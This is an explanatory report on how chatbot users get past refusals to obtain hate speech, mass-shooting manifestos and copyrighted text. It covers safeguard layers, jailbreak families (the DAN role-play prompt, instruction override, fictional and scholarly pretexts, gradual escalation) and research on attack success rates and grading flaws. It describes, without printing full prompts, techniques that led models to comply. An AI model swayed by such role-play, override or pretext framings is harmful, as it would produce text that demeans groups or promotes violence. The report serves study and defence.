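# Using chatbots to write hate speech, mass-shooting manifestos and copyright-infringing text: how users get past refusals, and how often it happens

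## What counts as this misuse, and how does a chatbot normally refuse it?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write their replies with a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word from patterns in the writing it was trained on. Such a model can imitate nearly any kind of writing, including kinds its maker doesn't want it to produce. The makers of these three chatbots, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forbid users to generate hateful abuse, propaganda for mass violence and infringing copies of other people's work, among other things, and train their models to refuse such requests. Users sometimes get the text anyway by disguising the request, arguing with the model or simply asking.

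### Where the lines run

Hate speech attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a race, a religion or a sexual orientation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, rules out "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes" such groups. Models may still discuss such language. In one example, a user asks for a sample of racist propaganda and an explanation of the harm it does. The model may quote one line if it labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people, but not if it only remarks on the line's age. The rule also depends on the target. A model may mock a short, balding professor who asks to be mocked, and may write a flatshare advertisement that excludes parents, but not one that excludes white people.

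A violent manifesto justifies or celebrates killing, often in the killer's own voice, and presents the act as an example to follow. Providers deal with manifestos under their rules on violent extremism. OpenAI forbids content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence" but allows factual or critical discussion in journalism, history and education. So a model should explain what the Islamic State group is but decline to write a recruiting pamphlet for it, even one that opens with a disclaimer.

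Requests for fiction are harder to judge. A novelist may need a page from a murderer's notebook, and that page is a manifesto once it is taken out of the novel. Anthropic lists fictional propaganda among the cases that call for judgement in its published guidance for Claude, because the model has to weigh the value of creative work against people who use it "as a shield". No rule about genre settles whether such a page is misuse, and two careful readers could disagree about it.

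Copyright protects the wording of a work for a limited term, but not its facts or ideas. It is therefore normally lawful to summarise a novel but not to reproduce a chapter. Exceptions for short quotations vary by country and rarely set a fixed word count. In OpenAI's example, a model asked for the lyrics of a song still in copyright should decline to give them in full and offer an analysis of the themes. OpenAI allows the model to translate, summarise or correct text that the user pastes into the conversation, on the assumption that the user has the right to use it, but not to fill in missing parts.

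### What the providers forbid, and what the law forbids

The *Model Spec* describes how a model should act, while usage policies set rules for users. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), developers use these policies to list prohibited content and reserve the power to limit or ban users who generate it.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit using its services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", for harassment, and for "attempts to infringe on intellectual property rights of others". They do not use the phrase "hate speech", so a demeaning essay that threatens nobody is more clearly covered by the company's rules for the model than by its rules for users. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) explicitly prohibits "hatred or hate speech", along with violent extremism and violations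 of intellectual property, though Google may make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior" or to infringe a third party's intellectual property.

All three companies also forbid bypassing their safeguards. OpenAI bans "circumventing our safeguards", Anthropic names jailbreaking, and Google gives the example of "manipulating the model to contravene our policies". A user who tries to trick a chatbot may break the terms of service even if the attempt fails.

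These are a company's terms, which differ from criminal law. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but is generally protected by the First Amendment in the United States. A provider with one worldwide policy will therefore refuse some text that its user could lawfully publish. Anthropic separately forbids breaking the laws "in your jurisdiction". Below, "forbidden" text means text that the provider forbids, whatever the local law. Copyright fits this definition less well, because whether a passage infringes is a legal question that a company's own definition cannot settle.

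### Harm in the text itself

Instructions for making a weapon are a common test of a model's safeguards, but they are a poor guide to these three kinds of text. A recipe for an explosive has to be correct and injures nobody until someone follows it, so a provider can reasonably consider how much a chatbot's answer adds to what the user could find in a library. Abuse of an ethnic group doesn't have to be accurate and needs only a reader to do harm. A manifesto is propaganda as soon as it is written. In copyright cases, the copy itself is the infringement, even if a hundred websites already carry the same lyrics.

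Anthropic makes a related distinction in its guidance between a model that itself produces something harmful or highly objectionable and a model that helps a person do harm later. It generally treats direct harm as worse than harm that happens through another person's free choice. The distinction has limits, because hateful text that one user reads and deletes hurts few people, and someone who asks for a manifesto may be planning an attack, which is a greater worry than the document. But it explains why a disclaimer or a fictional frame offers so little protection here, since anyone can delete the disclaimer or copy the speech out of the story and have the complete forbidden text.

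### The layers a request meets

**Safety training** comes first, before anyone uses the chatbot. Developers often begin by filtering the training data. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* cites OpenAI's account of removing some policy-violating material before it trained GPT-4. Developers then train the model further on conversations, reinforcing the replies they want, and the model learns which requests to decline. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team responsible for preventing misuse can have this training adjusted when its tests find harmful replies. This further training gives the model a tendency to refuse, spread across its many numerical parameters, rather than a list of banned topics to check. The wording of a request can therefore change whether the model refuses it.

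OpenAI ranks the instructions that a model may receive, and it places its rules on hateful content, violent extremism and creators' rights at the highest rank, "root", which neither the business deploying the model nor the user may override. The company concedes that its models in service "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A refusal can also be long and informative. In the pamphlet example, the recommended reply is to decline and then offer to explain how extremist recruitment works and how families can resist it.

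**The system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the operator (whoever runs the service) gives the model before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the one that opens every conversation in the Claude apps. That prompt supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. The model reads these instructions as text, in the same stream as the user's words, so they can steer a reply but cannot block one.

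**Moderation classifiers** are separate programs that label messages or replies as forbidden and can block them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, traditional classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples and usually have to be retrained when the policy changes. Anthropic uses versions of Claude as classifiers and can run several at once, each checking for a different harm. When one flags a conversation, the company can immediately add instructions to the system prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply.

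Google's *Safety settings* describes filters that check both the user's input and the model's output and return an error instead of blocked text. These filters act on how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be, so a crude insult may score higher than a polite essay with a worse message. Google lists adjustable filters for hate speech, harassment and jailbreaks, among others, but none for copyright.

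**Action against the account** comes last and may come long after the conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes automated detection backed by human review, with penalties that range from warnings to termination and depend partly on severity and past violations. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, users who repeatedly violate the policy can lose access to the AI product or have their whole Google account restricted. These penalties deter and remove repeat offenders but do nothing about text the user has already copied.

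People disagree about whether a provider should also alert the police. ABC News reported in *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) that 21 American prosecutors wrote to AI companies in December 2026, asking them to refer serious threats to police or mental health teams. According to the report, OpenAI has no policy requiring this. The prosecutors also want chatbots to enter a "crisis protocol" when a user combines an interest in firearms with violent intent, and they want it to stay in force even if the user calls the conversation role-play.

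### The same model by three routes

A user of a consumer app may encounter all of these layers, but two other ways of reaching a model involve fewer of them. A developer's software can send text straight to the provider's model through a programming interface, or API. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its files, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines.

| Layer | Consumer app | Programming interface | Downloaded model |
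|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Present | Present | Present until someone trains it away |
| System prompt | The provider's | Usually the developer's own, or none | Up to whoever runs the model |
| Moderation classifiers | The provider's | Varies by provider and settings | None, unless whoever runs the model adds them |
| Account action | Against the user | Against the developer, who may in turn act against users | None by the maker |

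Companies differ most in how they use classifiers, which the classifier row doesn't show. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default on the programming interface for Gemini 2.5 and later models, reasoning that the models are safe enough for most purposes without them. Developers can't turn off some other protections, but the examples Google gives in *Understand and configure safety settings* are child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, not hate speech, manifestos or copied books. In *API safeguards tools*, Anthropic suggests, but does not require, that developers screen prompts with a moderation service before they reach Claude, tag each user with an identifier and suspend repeat offenders.

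Even a chatbot's trained behaviour can vary with how people access it. Anthropic wants Claude to take more care in consumer products than through the programming interface with no system prompt, because vulnerable people are more likely to use the consumer products. A researcher who tests a model through the programming interface may therefore get replies that an app user would not, and this caveat applies to most published tests.

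Downloading a model removes nearly all the layers of protection. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, published with its open-weight models, warns that determined attackers could retrain them to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. A responsible business can rebuild some of the missing layers, for instance with gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI classifier that applies the developer's written policy, but someone who downloads a model to write hate speech has no reason to do so.

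### Jailbreaks and plain requests

A jailbreak is a request worded so that the chatbot produces text it would refuse if asked plainly. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a dangerous question that a model refuses when it is asked alone but answers in detail when a jailbreak prompt is added. They collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, on Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks.

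What counts as this misuse depends on the model as much as on the wording of the request. Shen and colleagues also tested Dolly, an early open model, and found that it answered about 86% of forbidden questions without a jailbreak, so users had few refusals to get past. When a news story reports that a chatbot wrote something vile, it matters whether the user got past a safeguard or simply asked, because these are different failures.

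### Three rates

Three figures measure the problem, and people regularly confuse them in public debate. The attempt rate is the share of real conversations in which a user tries to get forbidden text. The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that a human or automated grader judges to have produced such text. Prevalence is the share of all real conversations that contain it.

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations in a week. Users seek forbidden text in 2,000 of them, and the chatbot writes it in 300 of those 2,000 and in no others. As shares of all conversations, the attempt rate is 0.2% and the prevalence is 0.03%. If a laboratory tests the same chatbot with 200 carefully chosen jailbreaks and 120 work, the laboratory would report an attack success rate of 60%.

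All these numbers are correct, and a headline could use any of them. But multiplying the laboratory success rate by the rate of attempts doesn't reliably give the prevalence. Here it gives 60% of 0.2%, or 0.12%, which is four times the true figure of 0.03%. The estimate is too high because the laboratory picked strong jailbreaks, while this chatbot's users succeeded only 15% of the time, and many of them would have asked plainly or given up after one refusal. A weak enough test set would make the estimate too low.

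Anyone with access to a model can measure an attack success rate, but measuring attempt rates and prevalence requires data from real conversations, most of which are stored on the providers' servers.

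## Which kinds of request get past a refusal, and why do they work?

Most jailbreaks keep the forbidden subject but change the context of the request. The user gives the chatbot a character to play, tells it that its rules no longer apply, offers a respectable reason, or keeps asking. Developers have had the most success against the claim that the rules no longer apply, at least in their strongest models. Respectable reasons are much harder to deal with because novelists, teachers and researchers give the same reasons honestly.

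### What users try

Researchers study these tactics mainly through prompts that users post online and through public collections of conversations. For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues gathered 448 jailbreaks from forums and prompt-sharing sites and sorted them by hand. In 218 of them, nearly half, the user asked the chatbot to simulate a different AI, such as one that has special privileges or behaves in the opposite way. Another 141 gave the chatbot a persona or an imaginary scene, 42 dictated the form of the reply, and 37 combined several methods. Only ten relied mainly on a stated motive, such as research or a joke. The counts cover only prompts that people chose to share, which may differ a good deal from what they type in private.

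*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) draws instead on what people typed to chatbots. Its researchers took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged in two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They kept about 16,850 prompts that drew harmful replies from a small model with light safety training. They read roughly 200 of these, named 35 tactics, and had GPT-4 look for those tactics and new ones in the rest. GPT-4 marked 105,438 uses of a tactic, about six per prompt, and software grouped them into 5,688 clusters. Some were tactics missing from earlier lists, such as putting a content warning before the harmful text, blaming the model for not complying, or presenting the request as humour.

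The catalogue is better evidence of how varied the tactics are than of how well they work. A prompt could be included without ever having fooled a commercial chatbot. The number of clusters also depends on how similar two descriptions must be before the software counts them as one tactic. Prompts combine six tactics on average, so families such as role-play and override seldom appear alone, and nobody can cleanly credit a success to one of them.

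None of this takes much technical skill. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared the language of apparent jailbreaks with that of ordinary chat, using about 104,000 conversations sampled from a pool of 2.2 million. The differences in measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability were negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons. But the study counted any conversation in which software scored the user's messages as toxic as a jailbreak, so its "jailbreaks" include plain requests and simple rudeness. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found that many people who jailbreak want to explore the limits, entertain themselves or get information that the chatbot has refused them.

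### Why safety training leaves gaps

The usual explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two causes.

Wei and colleagues call one reason these requests work "competing objectives". A maker trains its model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline certain requests. These goals usually don't conflict, but a user can make them conflict by adding harmless-looking instructions about how to answer a forbidden request. The model has learned to follow such instructions. It also chooses each word based on the words before it, so a refusal becomes unlikely once a reply has begun as a willing answer. Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the instructions but not the forbidden request. GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful replies when they replaced the decisive wording with something neutral or reversed its meaning.

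The other cause is mismatched generalisation. General training covers far more languages, genres, formats and codes than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that safety training didn't cover, but not refuse it. WildTeaming gives some idea of the gap in public safety-training data. It sampled 500 prompts from each of three such datasets and found about two tactics per prompt, compared with six in real users' prompts. The leading companies' safety data is private and may well be broader.

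Wei and colleagues tested the two ideas by designing attacks based on them and trying these on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, and 317 written by GPT-4 that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly. The attacks got on-topic replies to more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the companies' tests. A reply counted if it addressed the request, even if it was poor or inaccurate.

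Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't stop these requests from getting past refusals. Developers would still be training models both to help and to refuse, and those goals conflict. A more capable model can also process requests that are disguised in more ways. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

When an attack designed around a theory succeeds, that is decent evidence for the theory, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are still not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still explains failures by the same two causes. Later work has added two narrower explanations, one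 about how models take on characters and one about how they rank instructions.

### Role-play framing and "Do Anything Now"

In role-play framing, the user asks the model to speak as a character or within a story where its rules supposedly do not apply. The best-known example is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, in which the user asks ChatGPT to become an AI that ignores its maker's policies. Among the 1,405 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected, the first DAN prompt appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. The original version and its close copies stopped spreading in October 2023. By then users had written longer variants that added other tactics, including claims that ChatGPT was running in a special developer mode.

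Most of the accounts that posted jailbreaks (632 of 803) did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

Role-play works partly because a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of writers and characters, including fanatics and fictional villains. Its developer then trains it to respond as a helpful assistant by default, but it can still imitate the others.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this assistant inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same questions as 275 different characters and as itself, and recorded its internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each word. In all three models, the characters differed mainly along a similar line, with consultants, reviewers and analysts towards one end and ghosts, bards and tricksters towards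 the other. The ordinary assistant was almost at the consultants' extreme. The version of Gemma from before assistant training showed nearly the same pattern, which suggests that makers build the assistant from human types already in the training text.

Lu and colleagues conclude that this later training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant. They tested three models on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. The models gave harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the instruction, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when asked the questions alone.

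These rates don't carry over directly to a consumer app, because the researchers put the character into the system prompt, which an app's user can't normally write, and tested open-weight models without moderation classifiers. They also pushed a model's internal activity towards the assistant end while it was replying. Harmful answers became less common, and the model often stayed on the topic but gave a harmless answer. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the assistant character causes some of the model's good behaviour.

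Moving a model away from its usual assistant character allows bad behaviour, but how harmful its replies are also depends largely on the role the user chooses. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet a model playing the demon gives more harmful replies.

Yu and colleagues found something similar when they altered parts of the most effective prompt in their collection. Renaming its characters made little difference. Removing either the description of the AI character as amoral or the demand that it never refuse cut the success rate by almost half, so both seem to have contributed.

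#### How well the 2023 prompts worked, and what a patch did

Shen and colleagues tested the prompts they had collected on six models of the time. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 forbidden categories, including hate speech but not manifestos or copyright, and reviewed the questions by hand. They put every question to each model with five jailbreaks from each of the 11 largest families and tried each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model.

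GPT-3.5 answered 13.3% of plain hate-speech questions, 58.7% of those with a jailbreak added, and 99.3% of those with the most effective jailbreak. For GPT-4, the figures were 24.0%, 51.2% and 100%. Safety training therefore blocked most plain requests, but a user who picked the right jailbreak from a website could get past it almost every time.

The researchers then repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5. The figures below are attack success rates averaged over all 13 categories.

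| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain question | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The figures in the plain-question column look alarming mainly because the 13 categories include political lobbying and legal and financial advice, which GPT-3.5 mostly gave to anyone who asked. More importantly, the column hardly changes after the November update, which seems to have made the model, or some safeguard around it, recognise jailbreaks without making it stricter about subjects. When Shen and colleagues attached the old jailbreak prompts to harmless questions, including a simple sum, the new version refused those too. They inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

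Such a safeguard is much better at stopping people who copy a famous prompt than people who write their own. When the researchers slightly reworded the most effective prompts, the top success rate rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. In a separate sample of 129 less popular prompts, three still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version. Jailbreaks are also hard to filter, because most of those in the collection closely resembled ordinary requests to play a game or act out a story.

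Creo and colleagues found an earlier improvement, which they attribute to model updates. In WildChat, the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, while the toxicity of users' messages hardly changed. Shen and colleagues, however, found the June version almost as easy to jailbreak as the March version. Both findings can be true, because an update can make a chatbot politer in ordinary conversations without stopping the most effective jailbreak prompts in circulation.

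All these figures describe chatbots from 2023, and the famous DAN prompts had largely stopped working on GPT-3.5 by that November. Role-play has kept working for longer than any one prompt. Lu and colleagues tested newer models than those in the DAN tests, and role-play still got past the models' refusals most of the time.

Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy that limited how far a model's internal activity could move from the assistant persona. On Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies to the role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional understanding. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a maker could build it into a chatbot, but someone running a downloaded model could leave it out.

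### Instruction override

In an instruction override, the user tells the model that its earlier rules are cancelled or claims the authority to change them. For instance, the user may pose as an administrator or say the model has already been freed from its restrictions.

This can work because the model reads the system prompt in the same stream of text as the user's messages and any web pages or documents it consults. Special markers show where each part begins, but they don't enforce anything, so the model has to learn to give some sources more weight than others.

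In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argue that models at the time often gave the user's instructions the same priority as the operator's. They compare such a model to a computer that runs every program with full control of the machine.

To fix this, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which instructions from different sources either agreed or clashed. If an operator sets up a bot to sell cars and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should follow both instructions because they are compatible. If the user tells the bot to become a gardening assistant, the model should carry on as though it had never seen that instruction, or refuse if it can't proceed. Training the model to ignore every user instruction would have been simpler, but it would have made the chatbot useless.

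Wallace and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training examples to test whether the model would still learn to resist them. Its resistance rose by more than 30%, but it also more often refused harmless requests that had been written to look like jailbreaks.

The lesson carried over even though a jailbreak often contradicts no written instruction. A rule against hateful content may exist only as a tendency the model learned in safety training, with nothing in the system prompt for the user to override. The top rank that OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives such a rule therefore takes effect only if training has taught the model to respect it.

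OpenAI has since extended the method. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-Mini simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN, while a second model kept writing new messages to try to make it break them. A short program, rather than another model, checked whether each reply followed the rules. Afterwards, GPT-5-Mini put the higher-ranking instruction first in 94.1% of cases on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Against people who adapted their attempts as they went, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

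The training included no harmful requests, but it also reduced unsafe replies to them, from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt contained a safety policy. The retrained model did slightly worse in conversation. Graders preferred GPT-5-Mini's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 71% of the time before the training and 66% of the time after it.

Those results come from a company testing its own model. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, tested 32 model configurations from several makers. HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in the subject but not in any one chatbot. When a user's request clashed with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. The rate was 98.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model. The wording of the rule also mattered. In matched cases where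 the user directly asked the model to break a rule, models followed the rule 78.3% of the time when it was simply stated, and 93.2% of the time when they were also told to ignore attempts to override it.

McCauley and colleagues mostly tested innocuous rules, such as a banned word or topic, with a single user message per test, so their results are better evidence of whether a model gives priority to the right instructions than of whether it will write hate speech. Rankings of authority also become harder to follow as levels are added. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models on rankings with many levels, and the best model got only 42.7% of the cases right. This is a bigger problem for software agents that take instructions from many sources than for a chat in which only a company and a user give instructions.

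In ordinary chat, simply telling a chatbot that its rules no longer apply has largely stopped working on the strongest commercial models. Some open-weight models are still vulnerable to it, and people still use it as part of longer prompts.

### Fictional and scholarly pretexts

A pretext gives the model a reason to help while leaving it in its ordinary role. The user says the text is for a novel, a lecture, a study of extremism or a test of the chatbot's safeguards. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) puts these pretexts in the same family as role-play because both move the request into a setting where it appears less serious.

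Competing objectives best explain why false pretexts work. Makers train chatbots to help writers and scholars, and they count it as a failure when a chatbot refuses a legitimate request. A false pretext exploits this intended helpfulness. The model also can't check the user's story, and a propagandist who claims to be a historian may ask for a sample of propaganda in exactly the same words as a real historian.

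The user study by Yu and colleagues shows how readily people discover this for themselves. They recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT before. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at five or below on a ten-point scale, and the researchers called them novices. They called the other half experts. Everyone had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. Participants saw no examples of jailbreaks beforehand, and they could try as often as they liked and stop when they liked. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help them write their prompts.

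Of the 46 novices, 39 began by typing the plain request, as did 11 of the 46 experts. All of these attempts failed. Next, 21 novices made small changes, such as asking the model to override its restrictions, and these failed too. Many novices succeeded by making up a story about why they needed the text. Some said they were trying to protect someone from harm, an approach the researchers hadn't seen in the 448 posted prompts. Everyone who tried this approach got at least one detailed answer.

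Yu and colleagues conclude that users often got past refusals whatever their expertise. Experts still had more separate successes and got more detailed results, while some novices got only refusals. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference.

This result doesn't apply directly to hate speech, because fake news was one of the easier kinds of forbidden text to get. Yu and colleagues also tried the posted jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, with people judging the replies. Prompts that relied on a disguised motive avoided a refusal in 39% of attempts at misinformation but only 12% of attempts at hate speech. For prompts that combined several methods, the figures were 40% and 27%, respectively. These figures count every reply short of an outright refusal, including vague and useless ones, so the share of attempts that produced usable hate speech must have been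 lower. The study supports the narrower claim that in 2023, people with no special knowledge could often get past a popular chatbot's refusal within one sitting.

Fiction can turn into role-play without the user announcing a role. In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that ordinary help with writing kept a model close to its assistant character, but requests to write in a particular author's voice tended to move it away. A request for a killer's notebook in the first person is probably harder for a model to refuse, both because it offers a legitimate reason to help and because it draws the model into the killer's voice.

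Makers can't patch this family of requests as OpenAI seems to have patched DAN, because refusing all dark fiction would fail many honest users. They can train a model to better distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones, though it will still have to guess at a user's purpose. WildTeaming presents a public training set of 262,000 requests and replies that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of similar form, both plain and disguised. Training on harmful examples alone risks teaching a model to refuse anything that looks suspicious. Models trained on all the types together struck the best balance, resisting jailbreaks while refusing few legitimate requests.

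### Persistence

Some users rely on persistence rather than a clever prompt. They may start with a permitted question and move towards the forbidden text in small steps, or they may insist, rephrase the request or claim that the model agreed to it earlier. Because a model's replies vary by chance, repeating the same request can also succeed, which makes success rates harder to interpret.

Escalation is hard for safety training to cover because each message may look harmless, with the intention visible only across the whole exchange. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that developers have mostly tested their defences on single messages. The conversation itself probably also makes the model more likely to comply. A model continues the text in front of it, and after several cooperative replies, another one fits the pattern better than a refusal.

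The evidence is mixed on how well it works to pressure a chatbot over several messages. At Sapienza University of Rome, Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students spend two hours each attacking a chatbot. The students produced 1,364 conversations with about three adversarial messages in each, and their tactics included insistence and false claims of earlier agreement. The target was Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, so the results are better evidence of what people try than of how a leading chatbot would respond. In the study by Yu and colleagues, two participants suggested further ideas only in the feedback survey, and one of these was gradual escalation. When the researchers tried it themselves, in what they describe as a limited check, GPT-3.5 refused halfway through, when the request became openly malicious.

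A long conversation may not be enough by itself to get past a refusal, and what the user says probably matters more. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 exchanges and tracked how far each model moved from its assistant character. The models stayed close to it throughout conversations about coding and writing, but drifted far from it when the user talked through emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. How close a model was to its assistant character depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on how close it had been before.

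This drift can happen without any bad intent. In some of the cases Lu and colleagues examined, a user tried to break the model, either with one prompt or by escalating slowly. In others, an emotional conversation led the model into harmful replies that nobody had sought, such as reinforcing a user's delusions. A developer that watches only for known jailbreaks would miss these conversations.

Refusal training aimed at single messages and classifiers that read one message at a time are poorly suited to stopping users who keep asking. Safeguards that consider a whole conversation or an account's history are better suited. For example, Anthropic can add instructions partway through a conversation, and OpenAI considers past violations. Someone running a downloaded model faces neither safeguard and can repeat a request indefinitely without anyone noticing.

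## How do researchers decide that an attempt succeeded?

When researchers send each forbidden request to a model once, the attack success rate is simple to calculate:

attack success rate = requests that drew forbidden text, according to the grader ÷ requests sent

The tester chooses the requests, the number of tries, the model's settings and the grader, and each choice can greatly change the measured success rate even when the model stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of models or jailbreaks are unsound for this reason.

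### Requests and settings

Some test sets contain requests that no provider forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 "harmful" requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. Models had answered 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak, but some requests only asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests listed as forbidden political activity, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two clearly didn't. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in that category and described them as a failure to enforce the policy.

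Repeated requests also distort the success rate. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular test set, are for bomb-making instructions, so a single weakness counts 24 times.

The most important setting is usually temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. At zero, the model gives nearly the same reply every time, and at higher values its replies vary. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of settings and collected 49 replies to each request under each combination. The chance that a single reply succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

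### Repeated tries

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A request that succeeds on 5% of tries therefore has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. A tester could honestly report either 5% or 64% for the same model, request and grader.

Published comparisons sometimes set one method's success rate over many tries against another's rate for a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own method, which varied a model's settings, and 31% for a rival method. Huang and colleagues took 392 replies per request for their own method and picked the most promising, but took only one reply per request for the rival. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98%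 chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Chu's 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks Chu and colleagues had tried on that model scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The graders weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that resending an unaltered request many times can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak.

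Real tries are not independent in the way the formula assumes, because the chance of success differs between requests. Researchers therefore can't simply put an average of 5% into the formula. If half the requests in a test succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, the average is 5%, but only 44% of requests will have succeeded at least once after 20 tries each, and more tries can't raise that figure above 50%.

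Users also react to a refusal by rewording the request or pressing on in the same conversation, so one try affects the next. The formula therefore describes a tester who resends the same request in new conversations much better than these users.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, instead estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The test requests concerned chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and nobody seems to have produced a similar estimate for hate speech or manifestos.

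### What graders get wrong

The crudest method is a program that searches each reply for stock refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as a success. It is cheap to run and anyone can repeat it. But the program will count a vague paragraph about tensions between communities as hate speech, a weak imitation with no call to violence as a manifesto, and a newly invented verse as an existing song's lyrics. It can also count a reply as a refusal when the model apologises and then writes the abuse anyway.

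Moderation classifiers estimate whether a text is harmful, not whether it fulfils the request. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that a reply can contain toxic language without answering, and that a harmful answer can be neutral in tone. A classifier might flag a history lesson that quotes a slur but pass a polite essay arguing that a minority should lose the vote. These classifiers also can't detect copyright infringement, since a copied chapter of a children's novel contains nothing toxic.

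Most recent studies use a language model as the judge, with written instructions for assessing each request and reply. Such a judge can consider context, but it may misjudge a reply because of its subject. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept spoken input, people and a judge labelled the same 500 replies. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 that people considered unsafe, but it wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 opened with a clear refusal, then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate. OpenAI recommends much the same kind of reply to a request for an extremist pamphlet, so a judge with this fault would penalise a model for following that recommendation.

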